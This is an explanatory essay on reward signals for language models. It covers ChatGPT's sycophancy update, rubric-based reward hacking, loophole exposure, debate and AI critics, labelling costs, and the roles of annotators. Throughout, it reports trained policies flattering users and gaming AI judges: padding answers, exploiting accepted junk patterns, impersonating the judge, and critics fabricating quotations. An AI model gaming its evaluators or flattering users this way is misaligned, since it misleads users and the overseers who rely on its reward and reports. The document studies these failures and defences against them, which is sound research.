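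OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. An update to ChatGPT added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with changes involving memory and newer data, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

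The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. The trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, people's immediate reactions, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

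Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has led models in real products to mislead people, but distinguish this from training on annotators' feedback. The distinction is plausible because an annotator checks an answer to someone else's question, while a user may be reading praise of their own business plan. Users may know better than anyone what they meant by a question and still be poor judges of whether they deserve praise.

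### A weaker judge and a stronger one

When the evaluator is an AI, researchers can measure reward hacking as it develops by having better models recheck the evaluator's verdicts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same rubrics to the same answers but did not affect the reward. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

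Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. They then calculated what share of these criteria, by rubric weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

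By the end of medical training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the panel rejected about two thirds of the new credit the judge was giving the policy. This would have been hard to predict from the judge's 82.9% agreement on ordinary answers. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, so it was not limited to small models.

With GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, even though the training reward kept rising. With GPT-OSS-120B as the evaluator, the score reached 31.6.

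The cases in which judges gave undeserved credit fell into three groups of similar size. In 36%, the answer met only some parts of a criterion that had several. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied or partly stated, and in 29% it accepted a related claim in place of the right one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. A policy trained against a better judge therefore has fewer errors to exploit, but they are of the same kinds. The panel may share some of these errors, in which case the true error rates are higher. Its unanimous rejections matched the verdicts of human experts about as well as physicians typically match one another.

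### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

Even the medical policy trained against the stronger judge looked worse when it was evaluated without the rubrics. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. Without the rubrics, it rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

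This probably happened because of what the rubrics left out. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as at least three symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% depended on the answer being free of errors or unwanted material. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing the ways it could mislead or ramble. As training went on, answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and made more claims, including more false ones. A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward such an answer, because a false claim doesn't lower the score if no criterion covers it.

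This explanation rests on correlations, since the researchers did not train on a more balanced rubric. The judges without rubrics were also told to rate conciseness and pay special attention to factual errors, so their preference partly reflects different criteria. But it is hard to justify making a medical answer less accurate in order to make it more complete.

### Making criteria hold together

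*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same reversal but attributes it to the way the verdicts are combined. After the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, its rubric coverage, which is its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on physician-written criteria that the researchers had kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria cover whether the answer gets the main decision right, for example by stating clearly that the user needs emergency care.

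When the prompt said only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the advice to seek care should not be lost in a long text.

The researchers could see this incentive before training began. When they edited the untrained model's answers to name an extra item without discussing it, the reward rose by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. Under a weighted sum, a policy that did both would receive a higher reward than one that did neither.

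Their remedy, ProRubric, bundles the criteria into two to five all-or-nothing groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here q_i is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if not, and W_k is the total weight of group k. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the policy meets the first two with independent probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 but never meets the third. If it learns to meet the third every time, its expected reward rises by only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the group's weight. Under an ordinary sum, the reward would rise by a third of the weight, regardless of the other two criteria. In practice the judge reads a description of each group and gives a single verdict. The description also names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels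 the group's credit.

ProRubric raised the score on the held-out criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, and coverage to 35.0. That recovers a little over a third of the drop, but the trained model still scores far below the untrained one. ProRubric still adds the scores of separate groups of criteria together, so a policy can make up for failing one group by satisfying another.

Physicians wrote the held-out criteria, but a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied them. In a separate check, it agreed with physicians slightly less than they agreed with one another. GPT-5.6-luna scored the same models at 33.7 before training, 14.4 after ordinary training and 20.3 after ProRubric. The two judges therefore ranked the models in the same order but differed on the size of the effect. In blind comparisons without a rubric, however, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's in about two thirds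 of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%. It is therefore unclear whether even ProRubric made the model better.

Both explanations for the reversal seem partly right. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them raised the held-out score to 34.9, so the method of combining verdicts matters. But keeping the ordinary sum and adding one criterion, that the answer should stay in scope and suit the person asking, also raised it, to 34.2. ProRubric with the same addition reached 43.1. Part of that gain comes from the new criterion covering much the same thing as the held-out ones.

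The effect also varies by subject. On a shared set of criteria for appropriateness, ordinary rubric training lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The researchers can't fully explain why writing scores rose.

### Which loophole a policy finds first

A developer who discovers that a judge accepts some worthless answer still doesn't know whether a policy will learn to give it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, predict this from both the judge's errors and the policy's habits:

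$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

An incorrect answer pattern earns about N × p × FPR rewards per training step, where N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of the policy's answers that follow the pattern, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is how often the judge accepts those answers as correct. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time earns about 6.1 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 1% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The policy should exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

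To test this, the researchers trained a small model on maths problems, with AI judges comparing its answers to reference answers. They studied 14 patterns, including a single opening brace, the words "Thought process:" and a bare claim that the answer is correct. The model almost never produced such answers unprompted (19 times in 174,760), so the researchers first trained it to produce them, at a different rate for each group of patterns. The model went on to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6.

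High accuracy did not protect a judge from being exploited. A judge that was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, which was 93.3% accurate, was exploited in one. The more accurate judge accepted the opening brace on 63% of problems, and the less accurate one on 13%.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training algorithm compares eight answers to the same prompt, and if the judge accepts a share q of them, each accepted answer pushes the policy with a strength of

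$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This is about 1.9 when q is 20% and 0.7 when it is 64%. When the policy rarely solves a problem, a worthless answer that the evaluator accepts may be the only one in its group counted as a success, so training reinforces it strongly.

Wang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a policy's existing behaviour affects how soon it exploits a bias. Their policies began exploiting the added biases anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and did so sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers.

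Lyu and colleagues' evidence comes from one small policy, known patterns and habits that the researchers had planted. Exposure also predicts only the first loophole, and in several runs the policy later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted even more often.

### What gets past people and what gets past models

Human annotators in a hurry accept fluent arguments, invented evidence and agreement with their own views. AI judges accept answers that are nearly right or only mention the right topic, and sometimes a stray punctuation mark that no person would take for an answer. Someone who reads a sample of the outputs can easily catch the cruder errors, but a plausible false statistic is harder to spot because it can persuade that reader as well as the annotators.

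A single AI judge's mistakes also give the policy a steadier signal to follow than annotators' individual quirks, which partly cancel out.

None of these studies trained the same policy once against people and once against a model, so they don't show which would do more damage.

### Defences and what they cost

A stronger judge helps reduce wrong verdicts, but it does not help when criteria are missing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares several other defences on the same medical task.

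| Training | Held-out physician criteria | Rubric coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with a strong penalty for drift | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| One overall rating against the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, with a moderate penalty for drift | 48.0 | 30.5 |

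The lower length limit shortened answers by 42% but hardly changed the held-out score, so length alone was not the problem. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented most of the harm, but only because the model learned much less. A single overall rating is simpler than ProRubric and did as well in medicine, though ProRubric did better in science. Adding a moderate penalty to ProRubric kept nearly half of its gain in coverage and made the loss on the physicians' criteria much smaller.

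A model trained without any reward, by imitating good answers from a related collection, did even better on this task. It scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria and about the same as ProRubric on coverage. But it lost 5.1 points on a test of graduate-level science, where ProRubric gained 2.8.

A developer can also stop training before the damage grows. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a warning sign that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare how probable those answers are with and without it:

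$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\right]$$

The average is per token, the unit of text that a model produces one at a time. A value near zero means that the policy answers much the same whether or not it can see the rubric. In all four main runs, Δ closely followed the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under GPT-4o-mini, the training reward instead peaked at or near the end of training. But Δ measures how far the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

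Blocking a known loophole does not necessarily stop a policy from exploiting its judge. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern outright. In two, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the policy had been exploiting a different one and did so again. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited, and the policy switched to another within 10 to 20 steps of when the first had taken hold in the original run.

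After withdrawing its GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let testers' concerns about behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings looked good. This lets people who are looking for faults overrule people who are reacting to answers. The check depends on testers noticing the problem, and Wen and colleagues warn that a model that has learned to mislead evaluators may mislead its developers too.

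## Cost, and work that evaluators cannot check unaided

Stronger judges, panels and human testers all make a reward harder to exploit, and all cost money. On everyday tasks, a developer mainly has to decide how much checking to pay for. On harder tasks, paying for more verdicts may not help, because the evaluator can't tell a correct output from a convincing mistake.

### The price of 95,000 verdicts

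Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, a preference label for two summaries of a Reddit post cost $0.06 from an AI and $0.67 from a person. The AI figure covers two GPT-4 runs, one for each order of the summaries, each with a prompt of about 830 tokens and 61 tokens of reasoning. The human figure is the length of the post and summaries, 304 words, multiplied by Google Cloud's annotation rate of about $0.11 per 50 words. Neither figure includes the cost of training the annotators or setting up the AI labelling, and expert annotators would have cost more.

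The gap is much wider in a recent training run. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, trained a small model to follow complicated instructions, with Gemini 3 Flash as the evaluator. Each of the 50 training steps used 32 prompts and eight answers to each prompt. The rubrics had 7.44 criteria on average, and the evaluator judged each criterion separately:

$$32 \times 8 \times 7.44 \times 50 \approx 95{,}000 \text{ verdicts}$$

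The evaluator's bill came to about $12, or roughly 80 verdicts for a cent.

The cost of getting the same verdicts from people depends on how fast they work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people using web searches checked about 25 AI-written sentences an hour for factual errors. Many criteria in the training run concerned format or phrasing, which are quicker to check, so the second row below assumes 30 seconds per check. The hourly rates are the averages that Dagens PS gives for AI trainers in general and for Mercor's experts.

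| Speed | Hours of work | Pay at $31 an hour | Pay at $111 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 verdicts an hour | 3,800 | $118,000 | $423,000 |
| 120 verdicts an hour | 790 | $25,000 | $88,000 |

Even the lowest figure is about 2,000 times the cost of using the AI, before the recruiter takes a share. Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors, so a medical run of this size could cost up to $950,000 at the slower speed.

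Time is a smaller obstacle than price in a run this short. A hundred annotators working at once could finish all 50 steps in 8 hours at the faster speed or 38 hours at the slower one, though the developer would have to keep them all waiting for each new batch.

Developers buy only enough human labels to train a reward model. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, puts a small contract at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Buyers often discard much of the early data while they and the supplier work out the instructions. They also can't stockpile labels easily, because labels are most useful when they compare outputs from the model in training or a closely related one. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on labels that never contribute to a final model, and says many new teams turn to AI feedback to avoid these problems. The price of a small contract shows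 why a small team might never consider human labels, though it isn't directly comparable to the cost of a $12 experiment, because a $500,000 contract can help train a general-purpose assistant.

### What the $12 left out

The training run produced only a small improvement. The model's average rubric score on 81 prompts kept out of training rose from 0.756 to 0.795 by step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45. Rao and Callison-Burch reported step 25 because it scored highest on those same prompts, which biases the result upward. When a different evaluator, GPT-5.4-mini, scored fresh answers, the gain was 0.023 and could have been due to chance. The score on the training prompts also fell late in the run, which is not the usual pattern of reward hacking.

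The $12 also excludes the cost of the rubrics, which experts had already written for a public dataset. They contain about 3,000 criteria for the 402 prompts. If an expert at $111 an hour needed half an hour per prompt, the rubrics would cost about $22,000, although other runs could reuse them.

Someone should also check the evaluator. If two experts each reviewed 500 of its verdicts, at 25 verdicts an hour, the check would take 40 hours of their time in total and cost about $4,400. Once the policy is as accurate as its evaluator, AI help can at most halve the number of human verdicts this check needs.

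A better evaluator adds little to the total cost. Rao and Callison-Burch also compared three AI research systems using two evaluators, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude cost five to six times as much. Both ranked the systems in the same order, but only Claude clearly separated the top two. At that ratio, the $12 bill would become $60 to $72. A cheap evaluator can end up giving a policy mostly undeserved credit, so the extra $48 to $60 seems worth spending.

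Paying for more copies of the same evaluator looks less worthwhile. On a set of chatbot conversations, taking a vote among three or five copies of Gemini raised accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. A panel of Gemini and two weaker models was less accurate than Gemini alone.

On these assumptions, the human work costs about $26,000 and the AI evaluator costs less than $100. AI evaluation makes each verdict almost free, so most of the remaining cost comes from deciding what to reward and checking that the evaluator rewards it.

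### When the policy outgrows its judge

An evaluator that can't tell whether an answer is right has to judge it by signs such as confidence or fluency, which a policy can learn to fake.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this in mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash (the policy) with a weaker model, Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the policy soon surpassed its accuracy. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's answers contained comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising.

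Human evaluators have the same difficulty, and they cost more as the work gets harder. In a 2024 OpenAI study, contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python took about 50 minutes to review each piece of AI-written code and still missed many of the bugs. At the $120 an hour that recruiters now offer some software engineers, according to PYMNTS, each review would cost about $100.

### AI critics for human reviewers

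That study, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested whether a model could help. The researchers trained a critic called CriticGPT to point out faults in code:

1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and describes it.
2. The contractor checks that an existing AI critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. Several AI critics review the code, and the contractor ranks their reviews.
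4. The researchers use the rankings to train the new critic by RLHF.

Because the contractor knows which bug was planted, a critic can't score well just by sounding thorough. CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers did. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and its longer critiques contained more real bugs and more false ones. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reviewers with this help outperformed unaided reviewers 60% of the time. The contractors mostly helped by removing false alarms. They often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own.

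### Debate before a weaker judge

A critic can also argue against an answer in front of a judge less capable than either side. The hope is that a flaw is easier to spot once someone has pointed to it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. In the baseline, a strong model solved the problem and argued for its solution. In the debate, a second copy of the model said whether it agreed and why. The gain below is in macro F1.

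| Solver and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | 15.7 |

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings without a gain, the judge did less checking with a critic than without one. This explanation is plausible, but five pairings are too few to confirm it.

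Where debate did help, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions, without rejecting many more right ones. Reducing wrong acceptances is more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections, because a policy exploits wrongly accepted answers. Almost all the gain came from the critic's first statement, so a developer could cut costs by skipping the rebuttals.

Kenton and colleagues went further and used debate during training, with the same model learning both roles. As the solver, it answered a problem, and as the critic, it argued that the answer was wrong. The judge then voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

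The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of a program. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Developers can't see when accuracy peaks on a task without known answers, so it helps if the method doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment.

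The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers imposed limits of up to 150 words. Even with these limits, it learned to object to correct answers, although one version of its prompt included an instruction to confirm them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver's answer. Letting the solver reply helped with the weakened judge but not with the ordinary one. Debate also took longer to reach its peak, partly because half of each batch went to training the critic.

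### Debate before people

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with human judges. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, which defended the wrong statement half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

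Debate clearly made people more accurate, but 57.6% is not far above guessing, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started below 50%. Combining several judges' verdicts in a weighted vote raised accuracy further, from 45.8% to 65.3%, but verdicts that accurate would still be a poor training signal on their own.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. Debate may still protect an AI judge against bad advice. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that a single adviser helped two AI judges more than debate did when the adviser was right, but badly misled them when it was wrong.

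### When the pair does worse than its better half

People can judge better with an AI's help and still do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI help performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

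The first two rows below come from one experiment in their collection, in which people made the final decision after seeing the AI's prediction. The remaining rows come from Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Fact-checking, people take doubtful cases | 81% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
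| The same, with AI-gathered evidence | 81% | 87.7% | 91.3% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it do so when they shouldn't.

Jain and colleagues avoided this by letting people overrule the AI only when its confidence was low. The AI checked each of 1,918 sentences 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those runs that agreed. People judged only the 280 sentences on which confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right about 60.5% of these, and a majority vote of people was right about 71.3%, so the combination was more accurate than the AI alone even though people were less accurate than the AI overall.

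The improvement was expensive, at around $60 for each additional correct verdict. The five or six ratings for each of the 280 sentences took about 60 hours at $31 an hour and corrected a net total of about 30 verdicts. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly larger than it would be on new ones.

Raters' accuracy also depended on which parts of the AI's work they saw. Seeing its search results and quotations helped them when its verdict was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they repeated more of its mistakes. Showing them two opposing AI arguments made no significant difference. In a later round, when raters had more practice, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The raters who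 received evidence worked later than the unaided ones, so some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may reflect practice.

### Proofs, and work that has no proof

In parts of mathematics, evaluators don't have to judge a proof unaided, because software can check it. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day. Lean can check a proof without anyone understanding why it works, and a persuasive style doesn't affect the result. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but that is far easier than checking the argument.

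A proof checker needs an exact definition of success, which most work lacks. A program can't verify that a summary of a long document kept what its reader needed, or that a research plan is worth a year's effort. Kenton and colleagues say debate is most needed for summaries, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. They also warn that plausible arguments may be harder to tell from sound ones in these tasks than in mathematics.

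Researchers have tested critics and debate mostly on planted bugs, competition problems and factual claims, because they need known answers to measure whether a judge improved. For work without known answers, they would need another standard, such as the verdict of experts given much more time or, for advice, its eventual outcome.

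## Whose judgement a reward expresses

When a task has no known answer, a reward can only record what some evaluator thought of an output. If the model then behaves badly, the party whose judgement it learned may not be the party responsible for its behaviour. For example, ChatGPT's users rewarded flattery with a thumbs-up, but OpenAI decided to train on their ratings and release the model.

### Three roles for an annotator

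*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that annotators can have three different roles and that developers rarely make clear which one they intend.

In the first role, which he calls extension, annotators judge as the system's designers would if the designers had time, so a designer who disagrees with a verdict can overrule it. In the second role, annotators supply evidence. They know something the designers don't, such as whether a dose is safe or what a community finds rude, so a designer who ignores their verdict is ignoring a reason to believe it.

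In the third role, authority, annotators decide because they represent the people the system affects, and their decisions carry weight even when designers think them mistaken. Coyne compares these annotators to a small legislature. In his view, a lone annotator lacks this authority, but a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample and the developer has agreed to accept their decisions.

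Suppose a user asks for the lyrics of a popular song that contains a slur, and the developer needs to know whether quoting them in full is offensive. The role the developer gives annotators affects every later step.

| | Extension | Evidence of community views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to recruit | People who judge as the designers do | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | A random, representative sample |
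| What to ask | Does this fit company policy? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to produce this? |
| Is disagreement an error? | Yes | No, it shows how opinion divides | No, people may legitimately differ |
| How to combine verdicts | Usually a single yes or no | The share who find it offensive | By a fair procedure, perhaps majority rule |

Suppose 100 annotators judge the answer and 30 call it offensive. Ten of the 100 belong to the group that the slur insults, and nine of those ten are among the 30. A developer using annotators to extend its own judgement treats the 30 as mistaken if company policy permits quotation. A developer that wants evidence of public opinion records 30%. A developer that has given the annotators authority has to choose a fair rule. A simple majority would reward the answer, but giving the insulted group's verdicts half the total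 weight would penalise it, because 57% of the weight would then be against it.

Coyne would treat annotators' judgements as evidence of community standards on offensiveness. He would want evidence about doses from people with medical knowledge. He would mostly let designers decide on tone, because a company has an interest in how its product sounds, and would give a representative group the authority to decide whether a model takes sides in political controversies. Each quality would have its own annotators, instructions and method of combining judgements.

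Coyne acknowledges that someone would still have to decide how to weigh the qualities when they conflict. His recommendation on offensiveness is also incomplete. A survey can show that 30% of people object to the lyrics, but the developer must decide whether 30% is too many, which is a question about authority.

### Disagreement worth keeping

Most preference datasets treat disagreement between annotators as error, whatever role the developer meant the annotators to play. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) object to this in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. They distinguish mistakes, such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button, from differences in what annotators value. For example, one may care more about accuracy and another about warmth.

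An analysis of two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, found disagreement in more than 30% of examples. Error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases, so at least 225 of every 1,000 examples contained disagreement with some other cause. These disagreements may not all reflect differences in values, since some questions are ambiguous.

Averaging hides such disagreements. Even if training needs a single score, developers can keep the individual ones. HelpSteer2 originally contained only the mean of five annotators' scores, but its developers later released each annotator's scores. Xu, Santosh and Plank want others to do the same, and compare this to a court that issues one binding ruling and also records the dissenting opinions.

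They go further and argue that preserving such differences is valuable in itself. Coyne's scheme suggests a limit. If two doctors disagree about a safe dose, at least one may be wrong, and a patient gains nothing from a model that represents both views equally. Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence of unstable ratings suggests another, because some disagreements reflect no settled view. Individual labels also help here, because a developer can't tell a consistent minority from a few careless annotators without knowing who gave each verdict.

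### Responsibility that only appears to move

Coyne considers two of the roles, extension and authority, flatly inconsistent. A developer can't claim that its annotators represent the public if it chose them for agreeing with its staff and overruled them whenever they disagreed.

Extension and evidence also usually conflict, because annotators can't follow both the designers' opinion and an independent standard when the two differ. They don't conflict if the designers want to follow the independent standard, for instance by accepting whatever doctors consider safe. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. For example, people can accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get the facts right and because the court chose the jurors at random.

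The roles can be hard to tell apart, as in InstructGPT. Coyne classes it as extension because OpenAI's researchers screened for annotators who agreed with them and said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But they also told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without specifying by whose standard. One annotator might apply company policy, another their own values and a third what they took to be public opinion. Coyne suggests that such confusion partly explains why annotators often disagree. This is plausible but untested. A developer could test it by giving similar groups of annotators differently worded instructions.

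Coyne's most serious criticism concerns what developers tell the public. A company that relies on independent experts or representative citizens has grounds for not interfering with their verdicts, so some responsibility passes to them. If the company advertises their independence but selects and corrects them to match its own views, it only appears to transfer responsibility. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering" and describes it as a risk, without accusing any company of doing it deliberately.

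Even real delegation may transfer less responsibility than Coyne allows. An annotator might spend a few minutes comparing two answers and never learn what the finished model does. The developer chooses the question, decides how much the annotator's verdict counts and releases the model. One reason to keep responsibility with developers, which Coyne himself gives, is that otherwise nobody may be responsible for the harm a model does.

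### A model applying a company's principles

Coyne applies the scheme to AI evaluators. In Constitutional AI, the company chooses the principles, so the model that applies them extends the company's judgement. But to decide whether an answer is offensive, the model also draws on how people used the word "offensive" in its training text. Coyne says this may reflect community standards, independent moral thinking or a mixture, so the reward combines roles that often conflict when people do the judging. If members of the public choose the principles, as in Collective Constitutional AI, the model extends their judgement rather than the company's.

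With the slur, for example, a company might intend its principle against offensive language to permit quotation from songs, while the model has learned a convention of never printing the word. The verdict alone doesn't show which of these the model followed. The company could find out by adding explicit permission for such quotations to the principle and checking whether the verdict changes.

The best argument that AI feedback indirectly expresses human judgement rests on a comparison with ordinary RLHF. In RLHF, a model also produces the rewards, by extrapolating from people's verdicts on other outputs. If those rewards express human judgement, then arguably so do the verdicts of an AI evaluator that learned from human writing, applies principles that people wrote and passes checks against human labels.

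AI feedback is sometimes closely tied to human judgement. For the Skywork reward model, Liu and colleagues gave their AI evaluators the same guideline as their human annotators, except for passages about using language models and web search. According to a WIRED report quoted on Slashdot, internal documents suggest that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, was using human raters to train a system that would rate answers automatically and replace the raters. In privacy experiments by Tamber and colleagues, the AI evaluator was useless without annotators' comments.

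The opposing argument is that a verdict can derive from human writing without being anyone's judgement. The people who wrote the training text disagreed with one another, and none of them chose how much their words would count. They were not a representative sample and never agreed to judge anything, so they can't give the verdict authority in Coyne's sense. Some verdicts also match no human view, as when an AI judge accepted a single opening brace as the answer to a maths problem. The connection to human judgement weakens further when each model ranks answers to train its successor, because each generation can add errors that no person has reviewed.

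Each argument fits some cases better than others. A reasonable test is whether the people who wrote the criteria would agree that the verdict is what they meant, and whether anyone checks often enough to find out. If staff have reviewed a sample of verdicts about song lyrics and corrected the ones they rejected, the rest can fairly be called the company's judgement. If nobody has reviewed any verdicts, the company has adopted a judgement without knowing what it is. Either way, the company is responsible for the result, because it chose the evaluator and a model can't be held to account.

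The origin of a verdict matters less for factual questions. If an AI evaluator finds an error in a clinical trial that every human reviewer missed, its verdict doesn't copy any person's, but people can check whether the error is there.

### Human labels that a chatbot produced

A developer can also be wrong about whether a person gave the verdict. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a report for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) describes contractors who lost their work on OpenAI's models for using AI to do it. Hundreds of OpenAI's contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers, including on whether the answers are too sycophantic. Some of the company's projects involve more than 10,000 contractors.

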